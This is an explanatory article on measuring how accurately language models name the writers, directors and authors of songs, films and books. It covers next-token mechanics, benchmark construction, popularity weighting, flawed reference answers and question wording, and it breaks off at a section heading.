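# How reliably language models answer single-fact questions about songs, films and books

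## What a language model does when asked who made a work

A large language model is a computer program that writes text. When people ask it who wrote a song or book, or who directed a film, it replies with an *attribution*, a statement of who made a work or had a given role in it. Many attributions are right, but others name the wrong person. Researchers call such plausible but false statements hallucinations. Because they read like correct answers, measuring how often a model errs requires a test with known answers.

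In *Why DO large language models hallucinate?*, published in May 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described the errors in an AI-written biography of the actor Harry Shearer, which Shearer had sent him. The biography was right that Shearer voices many characters in *The Simpsons* and played the bassist in *This Is Spinal Tap*, a 1984 spoof documentary about a heavy metal band, but it gave the bassist's name as David Stanhill instead of Derek Smalls. It also called Shearer British, though he comes from Los Angeles, and linked him to *Jaws*, which he says he had nothing to do with. It left out that he co-wrote *Spinal Tap*, wrote for and performed on *Saturday Night Live*, and wrote and directed a documentary about Hurricane Katrina.

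Marcus attributes the text to Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results, so the model may have had web pages to draw on. The case is therefore weak evidence of what a model can recall unaided. Marcus suspects that the model wrote "British" because the word often occurs near words for actors and comedians. He did not test this, and the film may be a more direct source of the error, since Spinal Tap is a fictional English band.

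### A subject, a relation and an answer

Grading that biography would mean pulling out a dozen claims and checking each one. A single-fact lookup is much easier to grade because it has just a subject, a relation and an answer. For the subject *This Is Spinal Tap* and the relation "director", the answer is Rob Reiner. For "Fortunate Son", the answer is John Fogerty if the relation is "songwriter" and Creedence Clearwater Revival if it is "performer". *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019) represents such a fact as a triple ⟨x, r, y⟩, where x is the subject, r the relation and y the answer. The tester gives the model a sentence that contains x and expresses r, with a blank for the answer, and counts the fact as known if the model's most probable filler is y.

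Triples are easy to turn into questions in bulk. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) created the PopQA test set using fixed question templates for 16 relations, including "Who was the director of [subj]?", "Who was the composer of [subj]?" and "Who is the author of [subj]?"

Asking who made a work is about the simplest test of a language model's factual reliability, because it requires no arithmetic, chain of inference or judgement of taste. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) described SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short questions, in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. They chose questions with one indisputable answer because arbitrary claims are hard to check and long answers contain dozens of them. They left open whether a good score on short answers carries over to long ones.

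### From the question to a name

Suppose the question is *closed-book*, meaning that the model has no search tool and no documents and must answer from its own parameters, the numbers that training has set. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*. The program first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network then computes a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. A function known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

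p(i) = exp(uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / τ)

Here uᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is a setting called temperature. "Charles" should have a high probability. The program picks it, adds it to the text and runs the computation again on the longer text. This time "Darwin" should have the highest probability. The program repeats this until it picks a token that marks the end.

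The answer depends partly on how the program picks each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same input gives the same output every time. Most systems instead draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. In a toy vocabulary of four tokens with logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, Jurafsky and Martin get probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08 at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises the highest probability to 0.95. If those four tokens opened the names of four songwriters, the model would start a name other than the most probable one in about 56 of 100 runs at temperature 1.

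A language model uses a function called softmax to give every possible next token a probability, without looking up the work in a file of credits. The probabilities always add up to one, some token always has the highest, and the model will give a name unless the opening words of "I don't know" score higher. A database, as *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* points out, returns what it has stored in response to a structured query, such as one for Barack Obama's place of birth. If it has stored nothing, it returns an empty result.

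Whether a model names the right person depends heavily on the first token of the name. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) measured how widely one small open model, Llama-3.1 8B, spread its probabilities at each token of its answers to trivia questions. The spread was widest at the first token and dropped sharply after it. The spread at the first token alone separated right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as the average over the whole answer. Few continuations make sense after "Charles", so a model that starts with the wrong first name will usually name the wrong person.

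In a language model, a pattern in the weights, the numbers that connect one part of the network to another, takes the place of a record. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives an idealised picture in which the connections leading out from the model's internal pattern for "Michael Jordan" encode the facts about Jordan, so recognising the name is enough to bring them up. Experiments support a version of this with more steps. A model is a stack of layers, and *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) found that layers gradually add associated information to the representation of the subject. Attention, the component that moves information between positions in the text, then extracts the requested attribute. Extraction raised the attribute from an average rank of about 1,000th among the candidate tokens to first. When the experimenters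 replaced the subject's representation with an earlier version containing less of the added information, extraction fell by up to half.

A language model stores a fact in more than one place. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) searched two open models for the smallest set of layers that a name must pass through before a given fact comes out. These sets often skipped layers, and the storage was redundant as well as scattered, so nobody can check a songwriter credit in such a model by looking it up in one place. Both models have only about eight billion parameters, and the details may differ in the largest systems.

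### Pretraining, post-training and thinking

The weights get their values mostly in *pretraining*, when the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Jurafsky and Martin give the example 'The author of "A Room of One's Own" is Virginia Woolf'. At each position the training procedure computes a loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. If the model gave "Virginia" a probability of 0.01, the loss there is 4.6; if it gave 0.5, the loss is 0.7. The model thus learns who wrote a work as a by-product of learning to predict text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) adds that the text carries no labels marking statements as true or false. A web page with the wrong songwriter trains the model in the same way as a page with the right one.

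*Post-training* turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Developers first train it on instructions and questions paired with suitable responses, then on pairs of responses in which people have marked the one they prefer. This stage strongly affects whether a model guesses or declines to answer when it lacks a fact. For instance, Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that makes the model decline to answer by default, and that a familiar name switches off, sometimes wrongly.

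Many recent models also produce *thinking*, intermediate text before the final answer, which can help even when a question has nothing to work out. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that on such questions the models tend to list candidate answers, recall related facts or describe a search they would make. The experimenters then removed statements that linked the answer to the question and fed the remaining recalled facts back to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These facts helped considerably more than dummy versions of the same input, even with thinking switched off. So on a closed-book question, thinking puts useful related facts into the text from which the model predicts the name, though it brings in no outside source.

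### Correct, wrong or declined

A reply to a single-fact question is *correct*, *wrong* or *declined*. A correct reply contains the reference answer, the one the tester counts as right, and nothing that contradicts it. A wrong reply contradicts the reference answer. In a declined reply, the model gives no answer, for instance by saying "I don't know" or telling the user to look it up. Wei and colleagues are strict about hedging. For the director of *This Is Spinal Tap*, they count "Rob Reiner" as correct, but both "Rob Reiner and Christopher Guest" and "Rob Reiner, and I think Guest directed too, but I'm not sure" as wrong.

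Two outcomes would not be enough, as OpenAI's figures for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA make plain.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than the other model, but it gave false answers almost three times as often. Whoever designs the scoring formula has to decide how heavily to penalize a wrong answer relative to a declined one.

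### Why songs, films and books are hard

There are more films than any person could learn the directors of. In a New Year letter to contributors, *IMDb Top Data Contributors for 2025*, Santoro (2026) put the film and television database at almost 26 million titles, 15 million names and 228 million credits. IMDb counts far more than films as titles. In a breakdown by IMDb (2024), only 676,123 of some 19 million titles were movies, and more than eight million were podcast episodes.

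Music is larger and more lopsided. Luminate's *2025 Year-End Music Report* (2026) counts 253 million audio tracks. Nearly half of them, 120.5 million, had ten streams or fewer in 2025, and 88% had no more than a thousand. Only 29 tracks passed a billion, and a band of about 541,000 tracks, roughly 0.2% of the total, accounted for 49.4% of all streaming. The report counts recordings, so a song with many versions appears many times. Streams measure listening, whereas a model learns from text, but people presumably write little about tracks that hardly anyone plays. *Popular but Wrong* (2025), which tests models on films and their directors among other things, counts the Wikipedia language editions that have a page on the subject, which is a closer proxy for written attention. Researchers often call the most popular, middling and least popular works in a collection its *head*, *torso* and *tail*.

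A title often fails to identify a single work. LCD Soundsystem, Michael Bublé and Edward Sharpe and the Magnetic Zeros all have a song called "Home", according to Far Out's *What is the most commonly used song title in history?*, so asking who wrote "Home" has several correct answers, each for a different song. The same article cites Billboard for "Hold On" as the most common title among charting songs. U.S. copyright law doesn't discourage people from reusing titles, which the U.S. Copyright Office's *Material not subject to copyright* lists among the things nobody can register. An older circular from the office, *Copyright Protection Not Available for Names, Titles, or Short Phrases*, notes that the office's records often show the same or closely similar titles for entirely different works.

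Even when it is clear which work is meant, "who made it" can have several answers. *This Is Spinal Tap* has one director and four credited writers, including Reiner and Shearer. A song may have a composer, a lyricist, a producer and a performer, and a hit version may be a cover by someone who wrote none of it. The music database MusicBrainz handles this by separating works from recordings and linking each person separately for each role. PS Audio's *Brainz the Size of a Planet Part II* mentions Brian Eno, who appears there as guitarist, composer, lyricist, arranger, producer, engineer and illustrator, among other roles. A model that names the singer when asked for the songwriter gives the wrong answer, even though the singer is connected to the song.

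### What "confident" can mean

People who call a wrong answer "confident" usually mean that it is worded as a flat statement, without a "perhaps", and often with details nobody asked for. *Why language models hallucinate*, the research paper behind OpenAI's announcement of the same name, shows three chatbots' answers to a question about the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, one of its authors. ChatGPT's answer was "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", from Carnegie Mellon in 2002. DeepSeek's had a different title and placed the work at Harvard in 2005, and Llama's had a third title, from MIT in 2007. All three titles and all three years were wrong.

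Confidence can also mean a percentage that the model states. Wei and colleagues asked models for their best guess and the percentage chance that it was correct. Answers with higher percentages were more often correct, but the models consistently overstated their chances. A model generates the percentage token by token, as it does the name, so the percentage is not a direct reading of its internal probabilities.

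The remaining sense is *the same answer on every repetition*. Wei and colleagues asked a model each question 100 times at temperature 1 and counted how often the most common answer came up. Answers that came up more often were more often correct. The method needs random sampling, because greedy decoding would return the same answer 100 times whether that answer was much more probable than the alternatives or only slightly more probable.

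These measures can disagree about a single reply. OpenAI reports that a widely used chatbot, asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation, gave three different wrong titles, all assertively. Its wording indicated high confidence, even though the variation in its answers indicated low confidence. A percentage or frequency is *calibrated* if it matches the share of answers that are right. Checking this requires reference answers, because a model can also return the same wrong songwriter 100 times out of 100.

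## Choosing the works and establishing the correct credits

The share of wrong answers depends heavily on which works a test includes. On one set of film questions from 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was right about 42% of the time with works weighted by audience size, but only 11 to 12% of the time with every catalogue entry weighted equally.

### Which credits to ask about

PopQA, the set of template questions built from the free database Wikidata, covers five credits: director, screenwriter, producer, composer and author. Its other eleven relations include birthplaces, capitals and colours. *When Not to Trust Language Models* found that models can guess some of these without knowing the fact. A model asked for a colour often gives a common one such as red, and models usually named the right country even for obscure places. Accuracy on authors and directors was lower, and in the larger models it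 rose clearly with the fame of the work. There are too many directors for a model to guess well, so credits are a good test of recall.

A model should be better at naming a well-known film's director than its producer or editor, because the director's credit probably appears more often in the training text. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) is a test that estimates a model's size from the obscure facts it can produce. Li argues that a model learns a fact only if that specific fact appears often enough in the training text. For example, thousands of pages mention a famous bridge, but few give the year it opened.

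The kinds of fact a test asks about can affect the score more than the choice of works. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a test from Meta with 18,171 questions, has 13 question templates for films and four for books. When only the kinds of question that people are likely to ask were kept, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 21.3% to 39.1% on books, but only from 41.7% to 43.8% on films. The full film set also includes questions about a crew member's profession or year of death, so its score doesn't measure how well a model names directors. A tester who wants to know how often a model names the wrong songwriter should ask about songwriters and report those results separately.

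### Where the reference answer comes from

IMDb is the obvious source for films, Goodreads for books and MusicBrainz for songs. Wikidata covers all three and links each work to its Wikipedia page, so it is convenient for building a test automatically. All four rely largely on volunteers, and they tend to contain different kinds of errors.

Li checked samples of obscure Wikidata entries against Wikipedia and other web sources. Between 67% and 100% of the film director credits passed, but only half of the screenwriter credits did. These percentages come from small samples, since Li made only about 120 such checks across all kinds of fact. The screenwriter errors show a clear pattern, in which Wikidata names someone who contributed to the source material or story instead of the screenwriter. For *Lady Snowblood*, it named Kazuo Kamimura, who drew the original manga, instead of Norio Osada. For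 *Twenty-Four Eyes*, it named the novelist, Sakae Tsuboi, instead of Keisuke Kinoshita, who wrote and directed the film. For *The Amazing Panda Adventure*, it named John Wilcox, who has a story credit but did not write the screenplay.

IMDb avoids some of this confusion because its pages mark a writer's contribution as novel, story or screenplay. A tester who copies only the names loses that distinction. The tester also has to filter out IMDb's many titles that are not films.

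Goodreads data can confuse a work with one of its editions. One example in Head-to-Tail asks who authored *The Taming of the Shrew* "(published in 2002)" and lists the answer as William Shakespeare and Roma Gill, the editor of a school edition of the play.

MusicBrainz stores songs and recordings separately, so a recording that nobody has linked to a song has a performer but no writer. A program that doesn't check for this may record the performer as the writer, or treat the song as having no writer.

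*Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (2025) sorts the bad reference answers in tests built from such databases into incorrect, outdated and incomplete ones. In its example of an incomplete answer, a vague question asks about an American actress known for a film she appeared in, and the reference lists only Lindsay Lohan, although Barbra Streisand and Angelina Jolie also fit. Film and book credits seldom go out of date, but they are often incomplete, because many works have several makers and a volunteer may have entered only one.

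A wrong reference answer makes a fact look very obscure. Li sorted questions into seven levels of obscurity according to which of six models could answer them. After Li corrected five reference answers, all five questions dropped from the seventh level to the fifth, because the models had already been giving the right answers.

The tester should check any question on which several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the reference answer. Checking only those questions would raise scores, since every correction would change an answer marked wrong to one marked right, so the tester should also check a random sample of the answers that the grader accepted. A second source helps if it wasn't copied from the first. For the few works that matter most, the film's own credits or the book's title page can settle the credit.

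### Which release dates to leave out

A model cannot reliably name the director of a film that came out after its training data ends. The simple rule is to exclude every work released after the earliest training cutoff among the models being compared.

It is also better to choose works released well before the cutoff. Sun and colleagues used an IMDb snapshot from May 2023 but kept nothing later than 2020. Their Goodreads data dated from 2017, and they kept nothing later than 2015. They did this partly because new works don't yet have enough votes or ratings to measure their popularity fairly. A work released a month before the cutoff will also appear rarely in the training text.

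Popularity figures need a cutoff date too. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) counted Wikipedia page views only up to December 2024, when its models' training data ended. Otherwise, an old film that became famous again in 2026 would look like a popular work that the model had failed to learn.

### Rules for ambiguous credits

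The tester needs a rule for each kind of ambiguous credit before seeing any answers, or they may be tempted to accept whatever a favoured model wrote.

| Ambiguity | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Songwriter or performer | John Fogerty wrote "Fortunate Son"; Creedence Clearwater Revival performed it | Name the role in the question. Never ask whose song it is. |
| Cover versions | Otis Redding wrote and first recorded "Respect"; Aretha Franklin had the bigger hit | For the songwriter, use the credit for the song itself. For the performer, give the year of the recording. |
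| Remakes and shared titles | William Wellman directed *A Star Is Born* in 1937, Bradley Cooper in 2018 | Put the release year in the question. If two works still fit, add the country or genre. |
| Co-authors | Terry Pratchett and Neil Gaiman wrote *Good Omens* | List every author. Accept any one of them unless the question asks for all. |
| Pseudonyms | J. K. Rowling published *The Cuckoo's Calling* as Robert Galbraith | Accept both names. |
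| Adaptations | Sakae Tsuboi wrote the novel *Twenty-Four Eyes*; Keisuke Kinoshita wrote the screenplay | Ask who wrote the screenplay, and leave novelists and story credits out of the reference answer. |
| Uncredited work | Walter Wanger produced *The Cocoanuts* without a credit | Ask who has the official credit. Drop the work if the only known answer is uncredited. |
| Edition dates | A 2002 school edition of *The Taming of the Shrew* | Use the year of first publication. Leave out editors, translators and illustrators. |

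Without such rules, some of PopQA's reference answers are incomplete or don't match the credits. For the producer of the 1998 film *The Faculty*, the reference answer is Robert Rodriguez alone. GPT-3, working from a retrieved passage, named his co-producer Elizabeth Avellan and was marked wrong. Without the passage, it named both producers and was marked correct. For *The Cocoanuts*, a 1929 Marx Brothers film, the reference answer is Wanger, whose name is not in the credits.

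Sometimes the official credit is wrong. Dalton Trumbo wrote the story for *Roman Holiday* while Hollywood had blacklisted him, and Ian McLellan Hunter received the credit. The Writers Guild restored Trumbo's name in 2011, so the training text contains both versions. A tester can accept either name, but dropping such a film loses little and avoids a dispute over the correct answer.

Accepting any one of several credited names makes some questions easier than others, because a song with eight writers has eight correct answers. It also means accepting "John Lennon" for "Yesterday", which is credited to Lennon and Paul McCartney although McCartney wrote it alone. One remedy is to keep only works with a single credited maker. That works for questions about film directors and novelists, but it would remove much of recent pop music. For songs, it is better to keep every work and report results separately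 by the number of accepted names.

Li takes the extra detail that identifies a work from a database field other than the answer, so that the question does not reveal the answer. For songs, the performer's name is usually a bad choice, though it is the natural one. If the singer wrote the song, the question contains the answer, and if someone else did, the question suggests a likely wrong answer. The year or the album is safer.

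Detail also makes a question easier. About 30% of the questions Li intended for the most obscure level were two levels easier once they included a year, a place or a genre. Adding detail is still usually justified, because without it about 12% of the obscure Wikidata questions could refer to any of several things with the same name.

### Sampling by popularity

After correcting the credits, the tester has to choose which works to include. A random draw from IMDb would yield almost entirely obscure works, while a list of famous films would greatly overstate the model's accuracy on the rest. Asking a language model to suggest works doesn't solve this problem. When Li had GPT-5 write questions at set levels of obscurity, about 82% fell in the two easiest levels, regardless of the level requested.

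Sun and colleagues solve this by dividing works into three groups according to the attention they receive:

1. Sort all entries from most to least popular, using the number of votes on IMDb or of ratings on Goodreads.
2. Go down the list, adding up the votes.
3. Cut the list where the running total reaches one third of all votes, and again at two thirds. The entries above the first cut are the head, those between the cuts are the torso, and the rest are the tail.
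4. Draw equal numbers of entries from each group for every question template.

Their example has twelve entries with 24 votes in total. The head is the single entry with eight votes. The torso is the next three entries, which have four, two and two votes. The tail is the remaining eight entries, which have one vote each. Each group has eight votes in total but a very different number of entries.

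On IMDb, the head contains 767 titles, the torso 4,113 and the tail 7,536,482. About 0.01% of the titles therefore received one third of all votes, and 99.94% of the titles are in the tail. Goodreads is less lopsided, with 3,150 books in the head, 7,304 in the torso and 126,134 in the tail. The Goodreads data contains fewer than 140,000 books, so it leaves out most of the world's obscure ones.

Both models below date from 2023, so the results are dated, but they still illustrate the method clearly. Each model was instructed to answer "unsure" if it did not know the answer. The figures are percentages of all questions in the group, and the remainder up to 100% is the share that the model declined to answer.

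| Model and group | Films: correct | Films: wrong | Books: correct | Books: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, head | 59.3 | 14.8 | 22.8 | 24.4 |
| GPT-4, torso | 55.0 | 16.9 | 24.3 | 21.8 |
| GPT-4, tail | 10.9 | 14.7 | 16.9 | 12.0 |
| Llama 2 70B, head | 39.2 | 28.2 | 15.0 | 52.2 |
| Llama 2 70B, torso | 33.9 | 29.8 | 12.9 | 54.4 |
| Llama 2 70B, tail | 10.7 | 44.9 | 3.1 | 56.9 |

GPT-4 and Llama 2, an open model from Meta, had similarly low accuracy on questions about obscure films. GPT-4 declined to answer about three quarters of these questions, whereas Llama 2 answered nearly half of them incorrectly.

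Some of the gaps in the table could be due to chance. Each film group has roughly 1,000 questions, so the margin of error is about plus or minus three percentage points for the head and two for the tail. GPT-4's drop from 59.3% to 55.0% between head and torso is barely larger than chance would produce, and the small rise for books is well within the range of chance. The drop from 55.0% to 10.9% between torso and tail is far too large to be due to chance.

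GPT-4's accuracy on books fell much less than its accuracy on films. One possible reason is that if every edition of a classic has its own entry, some of those entries will have few ratings and end up in the tail, although the work is famous. Sun and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### One model, two accuracies

To turn three group results into one figure, the tester multiplies each group's accuracy by a weight and adds up the products:

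A = w(head) × a(head) + w(torso) × a(torso) + w(tail) × a(tail)

Here a is the accuracy in a group, w is the group's weight, and the weights sum to one. Suppose that every vote counts equally. Each group holds a third of the votes, so each weight is 1/3, and GPT-4's accuracy on films is

(59.3 + 55.0 + 10.9) / 3 = 41.7%

If every title counts equally, the weights for the head, torso and tail are 0.0001, 0.0005 and 0.9994, and the result is 10.9%, the same as for the tail alone. Many of the film questions are about people, and the test measures a person's popularity by the votes for the titles they are known for. The head contains 0.48% of the people, the torso 1.21% and the tail 98.31%, so weighting by people gives 11.7%. Since the film set includes questions about both titles and people, the figure per entry is about 11 to 12%.

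The 42% estimates how often GPT-4 is right when people ask about films in proportion to how much attention the films get. It is the better guide to what an ordinary user will experience, but it is only an approximation, because it measures attention by votes rather than questions and because the test drew entries evenly within each group instead of favouring the most popular ones. The 11 to 12% estimates how often GPT-4 is right about an entry picked at random from the catalogue, which is the relevant figure for an archive or a streaming service that wants to fill in missing credits.

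For books, the two methods give 21.3% and 17.4%. This gap is much smaller because GPT-4's accuracy varied less between the groups and the tail makes up a smaller share of the Goodreads books.

Weighting affects the share of wrong answers differently from the share of correct ones. GPT-4 answered about 15% of film questions wrongly under either weighting, because it mostly declined to answer when it lacked the fact. Llama 2's share of wrong answers was 34% when each vote counts equally and about 45% when each entry does. If a paper doesn't specify its weighting, its published error rate could be based on either one.

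### PopQA and its results by popularity

PopQA includes the number of monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page for each of its 14,282 questions, rather than sorting them into fixed popularity groups. A tester can then plot accuracy against popularity and see where accuracy starts to fall.

Drawing facts evenly from Wikidata would have produced almost nothing but obscure ones, so *When Not to Trust Language Models* favoured better-known subjects. The program drew a random number R between 0 and 1 for each fact and kept the fact only if

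f > exp(8R − 6)

where f is how often the subject's names occur in an 800-megabyte sample of web text. Solving for R shows that the chance of keeping a fact is (ln f + 6) / 8, within the limits of 0 and 1. It rises with the logarithm of f and reaches certainty when f is about 7.4. If a subject's names never occur in the sample, f is zero and the fact can never get in. PopQA is thus well stocked with little-known works but contains none from the very end of the tail. The program also stopped taking facts for a relation once it had 2,000.

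GPT-3, the strongest model in that study, answered 35% of all the questions correctly but only 19% of the 4,000 least popular ones. GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, scored 25% and 16%. Popularity and accuracy were most closely linked for the director relation. The correlation between the logarithm of page views and a correct answer was about 0.4 for GPT-3 and about 0.1 for the smallest models, which answered few questions correctly even about famous subjects. Larger models outperformed smaller ones mainly on subjects with more than 10,000 views a month.

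Models may get some of PopQA's questions about less popular works wrong because the questions are ambiguous. Its templates contain only a title, so one question reads "Who was the director of Black?" and expects Sanjay Leela Bhansali, although other films share that title. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RIDIC*, built test sets of rivers, natural disasters and car models and found that shared names become more common as popularity falls. Among about 41,000 rivers with an English Wikipedia page, they counted 3,293 names that belong to more than one river. Obscure films and songs probably share titles more often too, so a test that leaves years out of its questions would overstate the gap between what models know about popular works and obscure ones.

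Newer models do not all follow the 2022 pattern. *Beyond Questions* (2026) tested models on 600 Wikidata entities at three levels of popularity. It measured recall, the share of known facts that a model produced, and precision, the share of its statements that were right. GPT-5.4's recall was 0.34 at the two lower levels and 0.47 at the highest, but its precision fell from 0.69 to 0.62 as popularity rose. DeepSeek V3.2's recall and precision both improved with popularity, while Llama 4 Scout's recall stayed at about 0.09 at all three levels. The entities were not specifically songs, films or books, but GPT-5.4's result suggests that a model's statements are not always more accurate when the subject is famous.

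### Which measure of popularity

Votes, page views and document counts are indirect measures. A tester who wants to know what users will experience needs to know how often people ask about a work, while one who wants to explain why a model fails needs to know how often the training text states the fact.

Votes and ratings are included in the catalogue and cover works that have no Wikipedia page, but like music streams they measure the size of a work's audience rather than how much has been written about it. Page views are free and work the same way for songs, films and books, but they restrict the test to subjects with a page, which can remove most of the tail. Braslavski and colleagues started with 426,449 rivers in Wikidata, of which only 40,914 had an English Wikipedia page. Excluding pages that editors had marked as incomplete left 17,783. They note that this tilted their sample towards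 popular items.

Document counts are the closest measure of what the model has seen, but they take a lot of computing, and most companies do not publish their training text. Mozafari and colleagues could count mentions only because they used OLMo, a family of models with public training data. Indexing the 7.4 trillion tokens in that data took 16 computers seven days. They also had to exclude ambiguous names, such as "us" for the United States. Ambiguity would be a much bigger problem with titles, since a count of the word "Home" does not show how often any of the songs called "Home" is mentioned.

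Page views distinguish the artworks mentioned most in the training text from those mentioned least, but they only weakly match the order within either group. Mozafari and colleagues compared page views with mentions for 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products, using the 200 most-mentioned and 200 least-mentioned entities of each type. The rank correlation was 0.755 overall and 0.713 for artworks, where 1 means that both measures give the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. Leaving out the middle raised these figures, because almost any measure of fame can tell the extremes apart. The correlation was only 0.160 among the most-mentioned artworks and 0.137 among the least-mentioned ones.

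*Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) compared page views from 2024 with the number of times each name occurred in 200,000 Wikipedia articles, rather than comparing extremes, and found a rank correlation of only 0.351. Page views can therefore sort works into a few broad groups, but they are not good enough to rank the works within a group.

*LMEnt* (2025) found that the number of training passages mentioning both the subject and the answer predicts accuracy on PopQA better than page views do. This makes sense because a page can discuss a song at length without naming its writer. If a model's training data is secret, a tester could estimate the count by searching a public collection of web text for the title and the answer together. Without this count, votes or page views are good enough for drawing the sample, provided that the tester publishes the value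 for each work so that others can regroup the results.

### How SimpleQA Verified cut 4,326 questions to 1,000

Some test builders start from an existing set of questions and clean it. For *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) cleaned OpenAI's SimpleQA, whose questions cover many subjects besides the arts.

| Step | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Keep one question per source page | 1,231 | 3,095 |
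| Remove questions with nearly the same meaning | 224 | 2,871 |
| Remove questions with nearly the same words | 207 | 2,664 |
| Remove questions whose source sites restrict AI companies' use of their pages | 809 | 1,855 |
| Balance the topics and types of answer | 637 | 1,218 |
| Remove questions whose sources disagree (names, dates and places) | 101 | 1,117 |
| Remove questions whose sources disagree (numbers) | 44 | 1,073 |
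| Remove questions that all the leading models answer correctly | 73 | 1,000 |

Most of the questions were removed for reasons other than wrong reference answers, such as repetition. The original set had 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded, probably because its writers had an incentive to reuse an easy formula. A test of song credits could have the same problem if it drew 119 songs from one band, since a model that knows the band would get nearly all of them right.

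The two checks for conflicting sources removed 145 of the remaining 1,218 questions (12%). SimpleQA had required every question to have sources from two different people, but many doubtful answers remained.

### The cost of choosing questions that models fail

The last step in the table removes good questions for being too easy, and Haas and colleagues also preferred hard questions in several of the earlier steps. When choosing among questions from the same source page, they picked one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly, if there was one. They did the same when removing near-duplicates and balancing topics.

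Dropping questions that every model gets right makes sense because they can't help distinguish better models from worse ones. The cleaning had also made the set easier. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, which combines overall accuracy with accuracy on attempted questions, rose from 54.0 to 58.4 as doubtful questions were removed and the rules for numerical answers became more lenient. Dropping the 73 easy questions lowered it to 55.6.

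If a tester keeps only the songs that models get wrong, the score no longer represents any real population of questions. A 60% error rate on those songs is not an estimate of the error rate on songs in general, whether famous or obscure. The result can be used to rank models, but not to predict how often a user will get a wrong name.

The method can distort even the ranking of models, because it lowers the scores of those used for the selection. Haas and colleagues compared each model's score on the new set with its score on the old one. GPT-4o, one of the three selectors, lost 3.5 points. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, successors to another selector, lost 4.0 and 4.4 points, while o4-mini, another OpenAI model, gained 2.9. Gemini models lost little or nothing, although one was also a selector, so selection may not be the whole explanation.

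The effect is easier to see in the results of Li, who used Gemini 3.1 Pro to define the two most obscure levels. The sixth level contains questions that it answered correctly and the next-strongest selector did not, and the seventh contains questions that it and all the other selectors failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94% on the sixth level, against 67% for GPT-5.5. On the seventh it scored 11%, while GPT-5.5 scored 20% and Gemini 3 Flash, a lighter model from the same family, scored 24%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored below the lighter model because its own earlier answers had determined which questions went into each level.

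Selecting questions that models fail also selects questions with wrong reference answers. If the reference names the wrong songwriter, a model that knows the right one appears to fail, and the question passes the filter for difficulty. The 12% of doubtful questions in SimpleQA Verified may therefore overstate the problem in the original set, because the check came after several rounds of selection for failure. A tester who selects for difficulty should check the reference answers afterwards, when the errors are most concentrated.

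Filtering in the opposite direction can also remove useful questions. Li dropped every question that a weaker model got right and a stronger one got wrong, assuming such questions were ambiguous. This removed about 15% of the candidates. Many probably were ambiguous, but on some the stronger model may have made a real mistake, which is exactly the kind of case needed to study wrong attributions.

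To get an error rate that is useful to users, the tester should draw works at random within each popularity group and keep every question with a sound reference answer, including those that all the models get right. If this yields too few errors to study, the tester can draw more of the least popular works and use the weights to correct for the extra draws. If the goal is to rank models and the tester must use hard questions, the ranking should exclude the models used to select them.

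## Wording the questions and running the test

Even with a reliable list of works and credits, the wording of the questions can change the share of wrong answers by ten percentage points or more.

### Four ways to ask about one song

In 1967 the Los Angeles band Love released the album *Forever Changes*. The band's leader, Arthur Lee, wrote most of it, but the guitarist Bryan MacLean wrote the little-known song "Old Man". Neil Young released a far more famous song with the same title in 1972.

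| Question | Defensible answers |
|---|---|
| Whose song is "Old Man"? | Neil Young, Love, Bryan MacLean |
| Whose song is "Old Man", from the 1967 album *Forever Changes*? | Love, Bryan MacLean |
| Who wrote the song "Old Man", from the 1967 album *Forever Changes*? | Bryan MacLean |
| The same question, followed by: Say "unsure" if you don't know. | Bryan MacLean, "unsure" |

When two songs share a title, a question that gives only the title mostly measures which song is more famous. Bryan MacLean and Neil Young each wrote a song called "Old Man". If the answer key lists only MacLean, marking "Neil Young" wrong penalises the model for a fault in the question.

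When a question includes the year, naming the creator of a more famous work with the same title is a real mistake. One question from Sun and colleagues asks who wrote *Choke* "(published in 1996)". The reference answer is Stuart Woods, but GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk, whose better-known novel of that title came out in 2001. People often type only a title, though, and a test that always adds the year cannot measure how often they are given the creator of a different work from the one they meant.

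Identifying the song with "by Love" instead of the album would point the model towards Arthur Lee. Asking "Who wrote" instead of "Whose song" means a model can no longer be marked correct for naming the band.

The last version separates some guesses from more confident answers. It also misses some knowledge, because a model may reply "unsure" when its best guess would have been MacLean.

### What permission to answer "unsure" changes

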